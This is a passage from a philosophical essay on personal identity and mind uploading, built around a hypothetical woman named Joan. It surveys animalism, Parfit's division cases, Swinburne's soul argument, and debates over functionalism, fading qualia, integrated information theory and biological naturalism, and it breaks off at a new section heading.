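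Animalists can also question the assumption that psychology is irrelevant to whether an organism persists, a reply Madden includes in a survey of the debate in *Personal Identity and the Self*. If psychology is relevant, the transplant may not separate Joan from her animal.

Real cases offer some support to each side. Olson observes that relatives of a patient in a vegetative state may think his life has lost its value, but they don't usually think he has gone and something else is lying in the bed. Prospective parents looking at a scan of a 12-week foetus think they are seeing someone who will later go to school, although a foetus has no psychology for the schoolchild to continue. Parfit's example for the other side was Nancy Cruzan, an American woman whose cerebrum stopped working in 1983 and whose body lived for seven more years. Her parents had her gravestone inscribed "Departed January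 11 1983" and "At Peace December 26 1990". An animalist can read "departed" as a figure of speech, but the word also fits the view that she left before the animal died.

### The brain in the vat

Suppose the surgeons stop halfway, with Joan's whole brain alive in a vat. Nobody has shown that a brain could think in this condition, but Olson grants it for the sake of argument. Then someone in the vat is worrying about Alan. Mark Johnston, another critic of animalism, calls her a remnant person and asks where she came from. If animalism is true, she doesn't seem to be Joan, who is lying on the table with an empty skull. Either she existed before the operation, in which case there were two people inside Joan's skin, or the surgeons created a person merely by cutting away flesh that had kept her brain alive. Olson adds that the animalist has the same trouble when the surgeons put the brain into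 Ruth, because the remnant person then seems to vanish, which means they destroy someone by giving her a body.

Olson finds this as hard to believe as Johnston does, and considers several ways to avoid it. The animal might shrink to the size of a brain, in which case the thinker in the vat would be Joan. But the body on the table may still be alive, with the same uninterrupted biological life, and anyone who takes this view then has to explain where that second animal came from.

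In a more ingenious proposal, which Olson credits to Madden, Joan's body goes on thinking with her brain even though the brain is no longer part of it. On this view, the best interpretation of a set of thoughts is the one under which as many of them as possible count as knowledge. Most of what the thinker in the vat believes about herself, such as that she went to school, is true of the animal and false of the brain, so the thoughts are about the animal and belong to it. Madden concedes that after long enough in the vat, with enough new beliefs, the thoughts would come to be about the brain, and the puzzle would then return.

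Peter van Inwagen's drastic solution is a theory of parts and wholes on which particles make up a larger thing only when their activity constitutes a life. On this view, organisms exist but detached brains do not. There are only particles arranged as a brain would be, so there is no remnant person. Olson writes, "These proposals are a bit wild, and I wish I had a better one."

His defence is that the constitution view, which he regards as animalism's main rival, has much the same problem. Its supporters must say that a brain constitutes a person in a vat but not in a skull, since otherwise there would be a second, smaller person inside Joan. That may be so, but animalism still has the problem, which doesn't arise if Joan was the size of a brain all along.

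### Embodied minds and thinking parts

The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that we are embodied minds. *Revisiting the argument from fetal potential* quotes his criterion that a person continues to exist as long as enough of the same brain keeps existing and working, without branching, to be capable of generating mental activity. No particular mental contents have to continue, so Joan could lose any given memory or value, and perhaps all of them, and still exist.

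Campbell and McMahan (2016), in *Animalism and the Varieties of Conjoined Twinning*, assume for simplicity that the mind is the brain. They identify a person with the working areas of her brain that give her the capacity for consciousness, leaving out any she could lose without losing that capacity. On their view, the animal is conscious only in the way a car honks, by having a part that does it. Like Shoemaker, they deny that the animal in Joan's chair thinks in the strict sense, but they take the thinker to be a part of the animal, while he takes it to be a material thing the same size as the animal.

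Campbell and McMahan's main argument against animalism concerns Abigail and Brittany Hensel, conjoined twins with two heads and one torso. Each twin has her own character and private mental life and controls the limbs on her own side, but they share a liver, intestines and a circulatory system. Campbell and McMahan count two people and one organism. The twins can't both be identical with the organism, and there is no more reason to identify it with one than with the other, so neither twin is an organism. If the twins are the same basic kind of thing as everyone else, Joan isn't an organism either.

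Animalists have more than one reply. *Conjoined twinning & biological individuation* accepts that such twins share a single human animal, and concludes that if animalism is true, one individual of our kind can be profoundly divided psychologically. That individual could then presumably have two sets of values at once. Francescotti (2022) asks whom the "we" in "we are animals" is meant to include. Excluding the twins would save the claim about Joan, but it would be strange if two women who talk, plan and quarrel as other people do were a fundamentally different kind of thing.

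Late in life, Parfit came to hold a view close to McMahan's, that each of us is the conscious, thinking and controlling part of a human animal. Olson (2015), in *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*, acknowledges that this view would solve many problems. Joan would go with her transplanted brain, she would be the thinker in the vat, and only one thing in her chair would think in the strict sense.

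But it is unclear which part Joan is. Olson suspects that Parfit needs the principle that a true thinker contains only what is directly involved in its thinking. Joan couldn't think without the blood her heart and lungs supply, so a defender of the principle has to explain why their involvement is only indirect. The principle also seems to generalise. A separate part of the animal, probably one without toenails, would do the walking, and Joan herself would never have walked anywhere. Worse, some neurons are active when she pictures a face and others when she tries to recall the name, so one thing in her head would do the picturing, another would do the recalling, and nothing would do both.

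Campbell and McMahan's definition avoids this last result because it includes only the areas needed for consciousness in general, not those needed for each mental act. But it has its own odd consequence. If Joan could still be conscious without the cells that store her attachment to Alan, those cells are not part of her, and what she cares about most depends on tissue outside her.

Another objection is that if Joan is her brain, and her brain ends up in a jar of formaldehyde, then she is in the jar. Parfit and McMahan want to say that she stopped existing when her brain lost its capacity for consciousness. She must then be a functioning brain, which stops existing when that capacity is lost, and not the ordinary brain, which can survive the loss. Olson objects that this puts two things made of the same matter in one skull, and Joan again can't tell which one she is. He also sees no better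 reason to believe in functioning brains than in "waking brains" that stop existing every night.

Campbell and McMahan reply that the functioning brain and the mere brain never exist at the same time, because the matter makes up a mere brain only once the capacity has gone. They took this from Olson's early account of animals and corpses, on which there is no corpse until the animal dies. Olson has since leaned towards denying that corpses exist, but he can hardly dismiss their reply as a trick when he once argued the same way.

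### Statues and clay

Lynne Rudder Baker holds that a person is the same size as the animal. In her view, Joan's body constitutes Joan without being identical with her. Philosophers usually illustrate this relation with a lump of clay that constitutes a statue. If someone squashes a clay statue of Socrates, the statue is gone but the lump remains, so the two were different things even though they were made of the same matter.

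Strictly speaking, there are then two thinkers in Joan's chair, but Baker holds that constitution is so close a relation that we can count them as one. Olson asks how two things with the same atoms, surroundings and history can differ so much that only one is an organism. The statue example makes it easier to believe that things can share their matter and still have different futures, but it gives much less support to the claim that a person could exchange all her matter at once. A statue can survive getting a new arm, but nobody thinks that a copy made elsewhere from its measurements would be the same statue.

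### Why a person cannot be transmitted

Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to escape the limits of human biology, often assume that a person could move from an organism into a computer. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson grants for the sake of argument that there could be people in computers, though biological accounts of consciousness put this in doubt. He objects that none of us could become one of those people.

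He regards the trouble about duplicates as a symptom of a more basic obstacle to uploading, which is that we are material things, made up entirely of matter. A material thing can change all its matter over time, as Joan does by eating and breathing, but it can't change all of it at once. Moving it requires moving at least some of its matter, which is why nobody can send a dog by telegraph. A scan may leave Joan's organism unharmed, injure it or scatter its atoms, but it doesn't turn the organism into information. The same goes for her brain, since no computer was once three pounds of soft tissue. So anyone who thinks Joan could be uploaded must also think that she is now neither an animal nor a brain.

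The argument does not directly apply to Moravec's surgery, in which some of the old matter remains at every step but the last. But the animalist Olson holds that no animal can have inorganic parts, so a patient with a metal leg is a slightly smaller animal with some metal attached. By that reasoning, Moravec's surgeon would leave Joan with an empty skull, connected to a machine that thinks as she used to. McMahan, according to a review of his book *The Ethics of Killing*, requires the same brain in order to distinguish a person from an exact copy. A scan plainly fails this requirement, but it is unclear whether a brain that turned to silicon over several months would fail it.

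Animalism and McMahan's view therefore both imply that the emulation produced by an ordinary scan-and-copy upload would be somebody new. Parfit said that a copy without his brain would not be him. But as Olson notes, the wording of Parfit's criterion implies that when there is only one copy, the question of whether it is the original person has no answer, because the copy has the original's psychology but none of the original's brain. Baker's view favours the transhumanists, since she thinks that people can survive a complete change of matter and that computers could have minds. As Olson observes, this implies that a computer could come to constitute Joan.

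Olson thinks the transhumanists' best hope is a theory on which objects extend through time as well as space and have temporal parts, such as Joan's adolescence. If any collection of parts makes up a whole, then an object that consists of Joan until midnight and a computer afterwards exists with or without a scan. Olson suggests that such an object, with a scan linking its two halves, is a person only if Joan has a selfish reason to care what happens to the later half.

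Olson tests this by imagining that kidnappers scan him harmlessly, start the emulation, and make him choose which of the two they will torture. Even if he were completely selfish, he says, he would much rather they tortured the emulation, so he doubts that uploading preserves what matters to him. A transhumanist could object that the test is biased because it leaves a living human being for him to prefer. Olson replies that his reason to care about someone's future shouldn't depend on who else is alive. He admits that he is not very confident about any of this.

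Olson's confidence is about who the emulation would be, not what it would be like. In another example, two societies own scans of Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants a psychological duplicate to question about his work, because its members feel that Wittgenstein has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein back to attract foreign visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing, which is awkward for anyone who believes that it could produce the original. But Olson allows that the duplicate would be as willing and able to answer the questions as Wittgenstein. If engineers could make such a duplicate of Joan, it would be as blunt as she is and as attached to the marsh, whether or not it was Joan.

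## Whether a person is anything more than body, brain and experiences

Animalists and people who think we are brains would both decide whether somebody is Joan by finding out what happened to Joan's body or brain. Richard Swinburne, an Oxford philosopher of religion, thinks that this could not settle the question. He argues on OUPblog that each human being has a body and an immaterial soul, and that the soul is the part that is conscious and makes the person who they are.

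### Swinburne's divided brain

Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes remove the cerebral hemisphere where the fits begin. According to Swinburne, whichever hemisphere they take, the patient keeps most of her memories and much the same character. He expects that surgeons will one day be able to connect a hemisphere to a different brain. Suppose they give Joan's left hemisphere to Ruth and her right hemisphere to a third woman, Nora, after removing both women's own hemispheres. Two women wake up, and each remembers Joan's childhood and claims to be her. Applied to the woman in Ruth's body, Swinburne's reasoning is:

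1. Everything we could discover about her body, brain, memories and character is logically compatible with her being Joan, and also with her not being Joan.
2. So if she is Joan, something we can't observe makes her Joan.
3. This can't be a material part, because we already know about all her material parts.
4. So it is an immaterial part, a soul, and Joan goes wherever her soul goes.

Normally a soul goes where its brain goes, Swinburne says, but after this operation nobody could find out where it had gone.

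A critic could say there is no fact to find out about whether someone is still the same person. If a carpenter replaces three legs of a table but keeps the top and the fourth leg, it may be neither true nor false that the old table still exists. Harold Noonan suggests treating "same person" the same way. In an extract from his book in The Philosophers' Magazine's *Summary of Are We Bodies or Souls?*, Swinburne replies with a variation on the case. A mad surgeon tells Joan that he will kill one of the two women after the operation, and that she must choose now which one. Joan wants to live, but if Noonan is right, her choice can't affect whether she survives, because it will be neither true nor false that she does. Swinburne thinks there could surely be a truth about whether she survives. Patients facing ordinary brain surgery hope to survive, and nobody thinks this hope is confused.

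The surgeon's offer shows how hard it would be to believe, on the operating table, that the question has no answer, but it doesn't show that there is one. Olson (2018), in *Swinburne's brain transplants*, objects that the argument relies on claims about what is possible that Swinburne has not established. Step 1 is vulnerable to this objection. We may be able to describe the woman in Ruth's body as Joan, or as somebody else, without contradicting ourselves, but that doesn't make both descriptions possible. Someone who knew no chemistry could describe water without hydrogen and find no contradiction, though such water is impossible.

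Swinburne can reply that "I" is unlike "water". He holds that everyone can know what they refer to by "I", according to The Philosophers' Magazine, and he uses this to defend Descartes' argument from the conceivability of existing without a body. If Joan knows what "I" refers to, perhaps no hidden fact about her nature can make a consistent story about herself impossible. But she can know which thing she means without knowing what kind of thing it is, so she could be referring to an animal without knowing it. Sailors likewise knew which animals they meant by "whales" long before anyone knew that whales were mammals.

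Step 3 also needs more argument. Baker, in *Swinburne on Substance Dualism*, denies that we have to choose between being complicated machines and being souls that interact with bodies. A further fact about identity might even be physical. The physicist Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, compares identity to fatherhood before genetics. When a woman had had more than one recent partner, people might reasonably have thought that a man was the father simply because he accepted the role and others treated him as the father. The discovery of DNA revealed a further fact that many people care about. Kent thinks a science of consciousness might similarly suggest a further fact about identity, for instance that a person can have only one successor even when two candidates are functionally identical. This is speculation, but Swinburne needs to rule it out before he can conclude that the missing fact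 is immaterial.

### Thoughts without a thinker

David Hume reports in *Of personal identity*, a section of a book he published in 1739, that whenever he looks for himself he finds only some perception, such as heat or cold, love or hatred. He concludes that people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions". He compares the mind to a theatre where perceptions come and go, but says we know nothing of any stage.

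On Hume's account, we believe in a lasting self because our imagination moves easily along a series of things that resemble and cause one another, and we mistake the series for a single thing. People do this when a brick church collapses and they call its stone replacement the same church. Hume also compares the mind to a republic, which can replace its members and even change its laws and constitution while remaining the same republic. A person can likewise change her character without losing her identity, so on this account Joan was still the same person after her conversion at 59.

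Many Buddhist philosophers go further and say that we don't exist at all. Brenner finds this view in an early Buddhist discourse, the *Anattalakkhaṇa Sutta*, and perhaps in Hume too. Buddhists often add that persons exist "conventionally". Roughly, this means it is correct and useful to say that Joan is coming to tea, but a complete list of what exists would not include her. On this view, Joan would not strictly survive uploading, but nobody has ever strictly survived a night's sleep either, so the problem is not specific to uploading.

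The best-known objection to the bundle view comes from Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid. In the passage reprinted as *Thomas Reid on the Mind as That Which Thinks*, Reid defines the mind as whatever in a man thinks, remembers, reasons and wills. In another passage, which Parfit (1984) quotes and answers in *Reasons and Persons*, Reid insists that he is not thought, action or feeling but something that thinks, acts and suffers. A bundle of thoughts seems no more able to think than a series of footsteps is to walk. In *Bundles*, Olson (2007) endorses the objection and adds that the bundle view can't easily avoid the problem of the thinking animal in Joan's chair. He also rejects as hopeless the related view that we are something like computer programs.

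Parfit grants that people are thinkers and not thoughts, but says this is true because of the way we talk and doesn't show that a thinker exists separately from a brain, a body and a series of events. He follows Georg Lichtenberg, who held that Descartes was entitled to say that thinking was going on, but not that a separate thing was doing it. The philosopher Bernard Williams saw a difficulty in reporting thoughts without mentioning a thinker. Suppose there is a thought that the tide is turning and another that the post is late. We can't tell from these reports whether the thoughts belong to one life or two, and it seems we could specify this only by naming the thinkers. Parfit answers that we can instead say which body each thought directly depends on. That seems to work, though an animalist, who holds that a person is a human animal, may feel that naming the body is just another way of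 naming the thinker.

Parfit also argues that a person's experiences are not unified by having a single owner. Surgeons have cut the fibres that join the two hemispheres to control epilepsy. In Parfit's simplified version of the tests that followed, a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. Each half displays a question about which colour she can see, and one hand writes "Red" while the other writes "Blue". Swinburne holds that anyone aware of one sensation is also aware of any other she is having at the same time. The patient is a counterexample to this if she is one person, and if she has become two, a believer in souls has to explain where the second soul came from.

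### Joan divides

Parfit uses the double transplant to reach a conclusion nearly opposite to Swinburne's. He starts from the claim that Joan would survive if surgeons moved her whole brain into Ruth's body, which an animalist would deny. People have also survived strokes that disabled one hemisphere, so he infers that Joan would survive if surgeons moved one hemisphere and destroyed the other. He then imagines that they move both, and both transplants succeed. Parfit assumes that each of her hemispheres can do everything the other can, which may not be true of anybody, and that surgeons could divide the lower brain, which he thinks will probably never be possible.

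Joan might be neither of the women who wake, one of them, or both. If she is neither, she has not survived, even though either transplant alone would have saved her. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" If she is only one of them, there is no reason for it to be one rather than the other. If she is both, she might be a single person with two bodies and a divided mind. The two women could then meet years later and play tennis without recognising each other, and Joan would be playing against herself. Or the women might be two people who together make up Joan, in which case a duel between them would have three people fighting in it.

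Parfit answers that these are different descriptions of one outcome. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, someone who knew what all its members did next could still ask whether the old party had survived, but would not be missing any fact. Similarly, once we know that each woman has half of Joan's brain and is psychologically continuous with her, we know all the facts. He thinks the best description is that Joan is neither woman, since one person can't be two. But she shouldn't regard the operation as death, because her relation to each woman contains everything that would have counted as survival if the other transplant had failed.

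He calls this relation R. It consists of psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. Connectedness is a matter of direct links, as when Joan remembers yesterday's walk or posts a letter she decided yesterday to send. It is strong when there are at least half as many such links over each day as in most actual lives. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. If PI is personal identity, and U is the fact that R holds between Joan and only one later person, then

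PI = R + U.

The argument that identity is not what matters depends on uniqueness (U) adding little. If a surgeon drops and destroys the half of Joan's brain meant for Nora, U holds and Joan wakes up in Ruth's body. If the second transplant succeeds, U fails and Joan wakes up in neither body. Nozick's closest-continuer view also makes identity depend, oddly, on events elsewhere, but for Parfit this affects only what we call the woman in Ruth's body. She has the same half-brain, memories and plans either way, so most of what matters must be in psychological continuity (R).

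Williams required that identity depend only on the relation between the two people, and never on a trivial difference. Requiring Joan's successor to have more than half her brain would meet the first requirement, since two people can't both have that. But then her survival could depend on a few cells, which would break the second requirement. Parfit concludes that no plausible criterion of identity meets both requirements, whereas a judgement about whether R holds meets the corresponding ones.

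Swinburne raises a serious objection to Parfit, Nozick and Lewis. Suppose Joan learns that the woman in Ruth's body will win a million dollars and that the woman in Nora's body will be tortured. If Joan partly survives as each, it seems she should expect an experience that is partly pleasant and partly terrible. But nobody will have such an experience, since one woman's will be wholly pleasant and the other's wholly terrible. As The Philosophers' Magazine reports, Swinburne concludes that it makes no sense for a person to be partly identical with someone.

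This works against anyone who thinks that identity itself comes in degrees. But Parfit says that when Joan divides, she is neither of the resulting women, and her relation to each contains what matters. She then has reason to welcome the prize and dread the torture, without expecting a mixture of the two. He even sees advantages in dividing, since someone who wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher could have one successor take up each career. Joan will still want to know whether she will feel the torture, and Parfit has to tell her that this question is empty, which he admits is hard to believe.

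### From Joan to Greta Garbo

The case of division leaves it possible that questions about identity always have answers, even if the answers matter little. Parfit uses his combined spectrum to argue that some of these questions have no answer. It combines two simpler series of operations. In the psychological spectrum, a surgeon keeps Joan's brain and flips switches that gradually give her Napoleon's memories and character. Each switch changes so little that she seems to survive them all. In the physical spectrum, surgeons replace 1%, 50% or 99% of her cells with exact duplicates, and again no small increase in the percentage seems enough to kill her.

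The combined spectrum uses cells that are not duplicates. Each case replaces slightly more of Joan than the one before, with cells that make her more like the film star Greta Garbo at the age of 30, in mind as well as body. In the last case scientists destroy Joan completely and build a copy of Garbo out of new matter. The argument then goes:

1. In the first case, where the surgeons do nothing, the woman who wakes is Joan.
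2. In the last case she is not, because she has no connection with Joan of any kind.
3. So either there is a sharp boundary between two neighbouring cases, or in some of the middle cases it is neither true nor false that the woman is Joan.
4. Neighbouring cases differ only by a few cells and a tiny psychological change, and no evidence could show where a boundary lay, not even the women's own opinions.
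5. It is harder to believe in such a boundary than to accept that the middle cases have no answer.

We could draw an arbitrary line anyway, as a club's members might decide whether theirs was the same club as one that had closed. But Joan would be irrational to treat a case just before that line as survival and the next case as death.

Swinburne accepts the boundary. He thinks it is at least comprehensible, unlike partial identity, and suspects that Parfit rejects the boundary only because he assumes that small causes have small effects. The Philosophers' Magazine gives his counterexamples. A butterfly's wings can cause a distant hurricane, and a tiny change in the amount of a chemical released between two neurons can determine whether the second fires. So replacing one more neuron might determine who wakes up.

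A hurricane does visible damage, but if one more neuron made Joan lose her soul, the woman who woke would still think and act almost exactly like the woman in the neighbouring case. Parfit allows that there could have been evidence of souls. Brain damage might have left people's minds intact up to some critical point and then replaced them completely. A Japanese woman might have remembered being a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age and burying a bracelet, and archaeologists might have found it where she said. Enough cases like hers would be evidence that something can carry memory without a brain. But we have no good evidence of this kind, and memory and character can fail a little at a time.

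Swinburne could still believe in a soul that leaves no such traces. But then, as Locke and Kant pointed out, one soul could replace another and inherit all its memories. Joan couldn't tell whether this had happened to her last night. Swinburne's claim that a soul normally stays with its brain would be very hard to support with evidence.

### What follows for an extrapolated mind

If Swinburne is right, how closely an emulation resembles Joan does not settle whether it is Joan. Engineers might run two emulations from a single scan, both as candid as she is and as fond of Alan. One of them might have her soul, or neither might, and nothing they said or did would show which was true. The woman who joined the religious order and lost interest in the marsh could have had Joan's soul throughout.

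According to The Philosophers' Magazine, Swinburne holds that events in the soul cause events in the brain, as well as the other way round. If so, a computer that reproduced only the physical workings of Joan's brain would leave out one of the causes of what she does, and might choose differently from her even if the engineers had copied every cell correctly. If it kept choosing as she would, then either it also had a soul or Joan's soul affected her choices less than Swinburne supposes.

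On Parfit's view, once we know how closely the emulation resembles Joan and how it descends from her, there may be nothing more to find out. He thinks any cause can be the right kind of cause for R, so a scan and a computer would be enough. Others who share his general view require a reliable cause, or the normal one, which is a continuing brain. Joan's values are among the links that make up R, so an emulation without her candour would lack part of what matters in survival, whether or not we called it Joan. The replica built from her letters gets its knowledge of her childhood from her through those letters, which might count for a little if any cause will do. The idealised Joan who has reflected for a thousand years could be fully continuous with the nurse but have hardly any direct links to her. How much this should trouble Joan depends on whether connectedness or continuity matters more,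 and the definition of R leaves that open.

Late in life Parfit came to think that a copy without his brain would not be him, but his argument about division implies that this need not make being replaced by the copy much worse than ordinary survival. He found that hard to feel. In *Reasons and Persons*, he says that he might lose his nerve at the teletransporter and pay more to go by spaceship, just as people are afraid at a skyscraper window even though they know they are safe. He also thinks that ordinary survival is worse than it used to seem. "Ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and having a Replica," he writes, because neither involves the further fact that people hope for.

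However, R can hold only between minds. If a computer running Joan's pattern has no memories or desires, it doesn't stand in that relation to her at all, even if its letters to Alan are exactly what she would have written.

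## Whether running the pattern would produce a mind

Whether a computer running Joan's pattern would have memories or desires depends partly on what memories and desires are. In the 1950s the philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart argued that sensations are brain processes, and others soon extended this identity theory to mental states in general. They meant the kind of identity that scientists discover, such as that lightning is an electrical discharge. If they are right, Joan's pain when she stubs her toe is a particular kind of activity in her nerve cells, and a machine without nerve cells can't have that pain, even if it behaves as though it does.

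### From brain states to functions

In 1967 Hilary Putnam objected that the identity theory ties pain too closely to one kind of nervous system. An octopus seems to feel pain, although its nervous system evolved separately from ours and has a very different layout. If the same mental state can occur with different physical states, which philosophers call multiple realisation, it can't be identical with any one of them. An identity theorist can answer that pain in people is one physical state and pain in octopuses another, but must then explain what makes both of them pain. The natural answer is that they play the same role. Injury causes them, and they make the animal pull away and protect the wound.

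Functionalists turn that answer into a general theory. They define a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of. Joan's worry about Alan starts when his letter is late, grows when she remembers his last illness, and makes her pick up the phone. On this view, anything that plays the same role in the same kind of system is the same kind of worry. Her values would be functional states too, so a computer with states in the right roles could care about candour.

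Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, thinks that multiple realisation rests more on intuition than on evidence. Neuroscientists work out what the mental functions are by studying the brain, rather than listing them beforehand and then looking for what performs them. Their findings about the visual cortex, for instance, led them to distinguish seeing consciously from merely processing visual information. Wang is right about the method, but it doesn't show that only brains can have minds.

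Functionalism also doesn't imply that every material would work. A mousetrap can be made of wood or steel, but butter is too soft. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, separates functionalism from the stronger claim that the right computations are enough for consciousness. He uses "computation" to mean what a digital computer does, which is to apply a finite set of rules to a finite set of symbols. Digestion, for example, is a function, but calculation alone can't break down food. Anyone who expects an emulation of Joan to be conscious has to assume the stronger claim, or something close to it.

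Ned Block argued against functionalism by imagining that the people of China each play the part of a brain cell, passing signals by radio according to instructions. If functionalism is true, the whole population should have a mind like Joan's. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, agrees that this sounds absurd but doesn't think it refutes functionalism, since nobody has tried it. David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, observes that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should produce consciousness, and they do. Since there were intuitions on both sides, he looked for an argument that would decide between them.

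### One neuron at a time

Chalmers defines a system's functional organisation by how many components it has, what states each can be in, how each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on those states. Nothing else about the components matters to the organisation. He argues that two systems have the same kind of experience if they share this organisation in enough detail to fix their behaviour and are in corresponding states. For a brain, the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

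His argument uses gradual replacement, like his argument about surviving an upload, but here the question is only whether anyone would be conscious at the end. Suppose Joan is on the marsh at sunrise with a headache, seeing an orange sky and hearing noisy geese, and that she has a silicon duplicate with the same functional organisation.

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the duplicate has no experiences.
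2. A series of small changes leads from Joan to the duplicate. At each step surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, so her functional organisation and her behaviour never change.
3. Joan has vivid experiences at the start and none at the end, so along the way they either vanish all at once or fade.
4. They don't vanish all at once. Otherwise replacing a single neuron could switch off everything she sees and hears, and no known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
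5. They don't fade. Otherwise there would be a woman midway who was conscious and reasoning perfectly well, yet wrong about almost everything she was experiencing.
6. So the duplicate has experiences after all.

Halfway through, the woman would say that the sky was blazing and the geese deafening, while experiencing a murky pink and a distant murmur. Chalmers admits that this is logically possible but thinks it very unlikely in the actual world, where people who are alert and thinking clearly can generally tell what their experiences are like. When someone's experience fades as she falls asleep, her ability to respond fades too.

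In John Searle's version of the operation, the patient notices that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that no part of her brain could be producing the panic. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the operation, and Searle can't attribute the panic to the chips because he denies that running a program is enough to produce a mind.

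Critics have challenged each of steps 2 to 5. Some patients with brain damage are blind and sincerely deny it, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas the woman whose brain is half silicon reasons as well as Joan. Block finds this answer circular, according to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen 2025). If her introspection fails completely, that is itself an impairment, and Chalmers can deny it only by assuming that whatever keeps its functional organisation must be healthy. The objection is fair, because our knowledge that introspection is fairly reliable comes from ordinary brains.

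Mogensen offers an alternative that doesn't require her to be mistaken. Suppose an experience is a certain pattern of activity across a whole living brain. He compares the operation to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. At some stage there is no definite answer to whether a bronze of Aristotle is on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, there may be no definite answer to whether the woman midway through the operation has Joan's vivid experience, but she definitely has no other experience. Her experience then neither fades nor vanishes when a particular neuron is replaced, and nobody who is definitely conscious is wrong about it.

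This answer to Chalmers works only if no part of the brain's activity is conscious by itself. Otherwise, surgeons could begin by replacing all the neurons that handle vision, leaving a woman who heard the geese but saw nothing, and didn't notice that she couldn't see. Mogensen points out that Chalmers accepts, with some caveats, that the parts of an experience depend on the whole. A drawback is that if Joan screams with a headache when her brain is half silicon, there may be no fact about whether it hurts. Mogensen shows that someone who believes consciousness is biological can answer Chalmers consistently, but not that consciousness is biological.

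Seth reports a more practical objection from the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, who doubt that any chip could do everything a neuron does. Nitric oxide, which carries signals in the brain, passes through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some neurons apparently fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals, so their signalling also helps keep them alive. Wang agrees that no silicon part could match a neuron under the actual laws of nature. Chalmers can accept all this, because he claims only that *if* something has the same functional organisation as Joan, it has the same experiences. But if only another living brain could have that organisation, his claim is of little use to someone hoping to be uploaded.

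Even a successful argument of this kind would leave open whether the duplicate sees orange where Joan sees orange. To settle that, Chalmers imagines fitting her with a silicon copy of one brain circuit and a switch that passes control between the copy and the original. If the two circuits produced different colours, the sky would flip between orange and blue while she watched, and she would notice nothing. He finds this even harder to believe than fading. Schwitzgebel (2010) disagrees in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, arguing that introspection might well miss a real change in experience if the back of the brain sends exactly the same signals to the front either way. According to Mogensen, Chalmers has since come to think the fading argument is the stronger of the two.

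### Simulating a mind and having one

Searle argued that people who believe a computer could have a mind confuse simulation with duplication. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, and he saw no reason to expect a simulated brain to understand anything. He thought that brains cause minds through particular causal powers, much as stomachs digest food, and that a program lacks the brain's powers. He imagined a system of water pipes whose valves open and close in the same order as neurons fire in someone who understands a story. He thought it obvious that the pipes would understand nothing.

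Some simulations, however, are real instances of what they simulate. In a discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant replies that a simulated calculator really does add and multiply. So the comparison with storms helps only if we already know that minds are more like weather than like arithmetic. Seth accepts that a simulated brain would be conscious if computation were enough for consciousness, but he doubts that it is. He says, however, that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as intelligence, because intelligence is a matter of what a system does.

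It is unclear whether an unconscious emulation of Joan would share her values. It could make her choices and state her judgements, but it would have none of her feelings. A functionalist about values might say that it cared about Alan without feeling anything. Someone who thinks that caring about a person requires feeling glad or afraid for them would say that it only behaved as if it cared.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, makes the answer depend on the hardware. Tononi uses a quantity called Φ to measure how far the physical parts of a system constrain one another's past and future states as a whole, beyond what they do separately. He holds that the more Φ a system has, the more conscious it is. A brain has a lot of Φ because its cells are densely connected in loops. An ordinary computer has almost none, whatever program it runs,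 because each of its transistors affects only a few others. An emulation of Joan on such a computer would therefore be unconscious, but a machine with a physical part for each neuron, wired as her brain is, might be conscious.

Tononi and Chalmers could thus agree about the chips in Joan's skull and disagree about the software. Chalmers extends his argument by replacing each neuron with a tiny clerk, then letting the clerks double up until one clerk does all the work from written records. He thinks the system would still be conscious, as long as the records affected one another in the right way. On Tononi's theory, this doubling up could destroy consciousness, because it changes which physical things act on which. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised the strongest objection to the theory in 2014, when he showed that a large enough array of simple logic gates, doing nothing intelligent,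 would have more Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted the result and concluded that such an array would be conscious, but most people will see it as a reason to doubt the measure.

Seth's own view, biological naturalism, is that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors. Many of these predictions are about the body and help keep its temperature, blood chemistry and so on within safe limits. He thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad. Even single cells constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive, so he finds no level of the brain at which software separates from hardware.

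This is a plausible account of why human experience has so much to do with the body. It doesn't yet show that a nonliving system that regulated itself in the same way would feel nothing, and Seth says his arguments don't disprove the opposing view. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Another reply, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

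Seth and Wang also appeal to "mortal computation", meaning computation that can't outlast the particular hardware that does it. An ordinary program can move to another computer unchanged, but a brain learns by adapting to the quirks of its own cells, so what it has learned may be useless in any other brain. Wang infers that an upload either isn't conscious, in which case there is no point in its continuing, or has a consciousness that belongs to it and not to the original. But an engineer emulating Joan would copy the quirks of her cells too. Wang would say that a computer which represents those quirks still doesn't have them, which again raises the question of whether simulating a brain is like simulating a storm or like simulating a calculator.

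### Swampman and the scan

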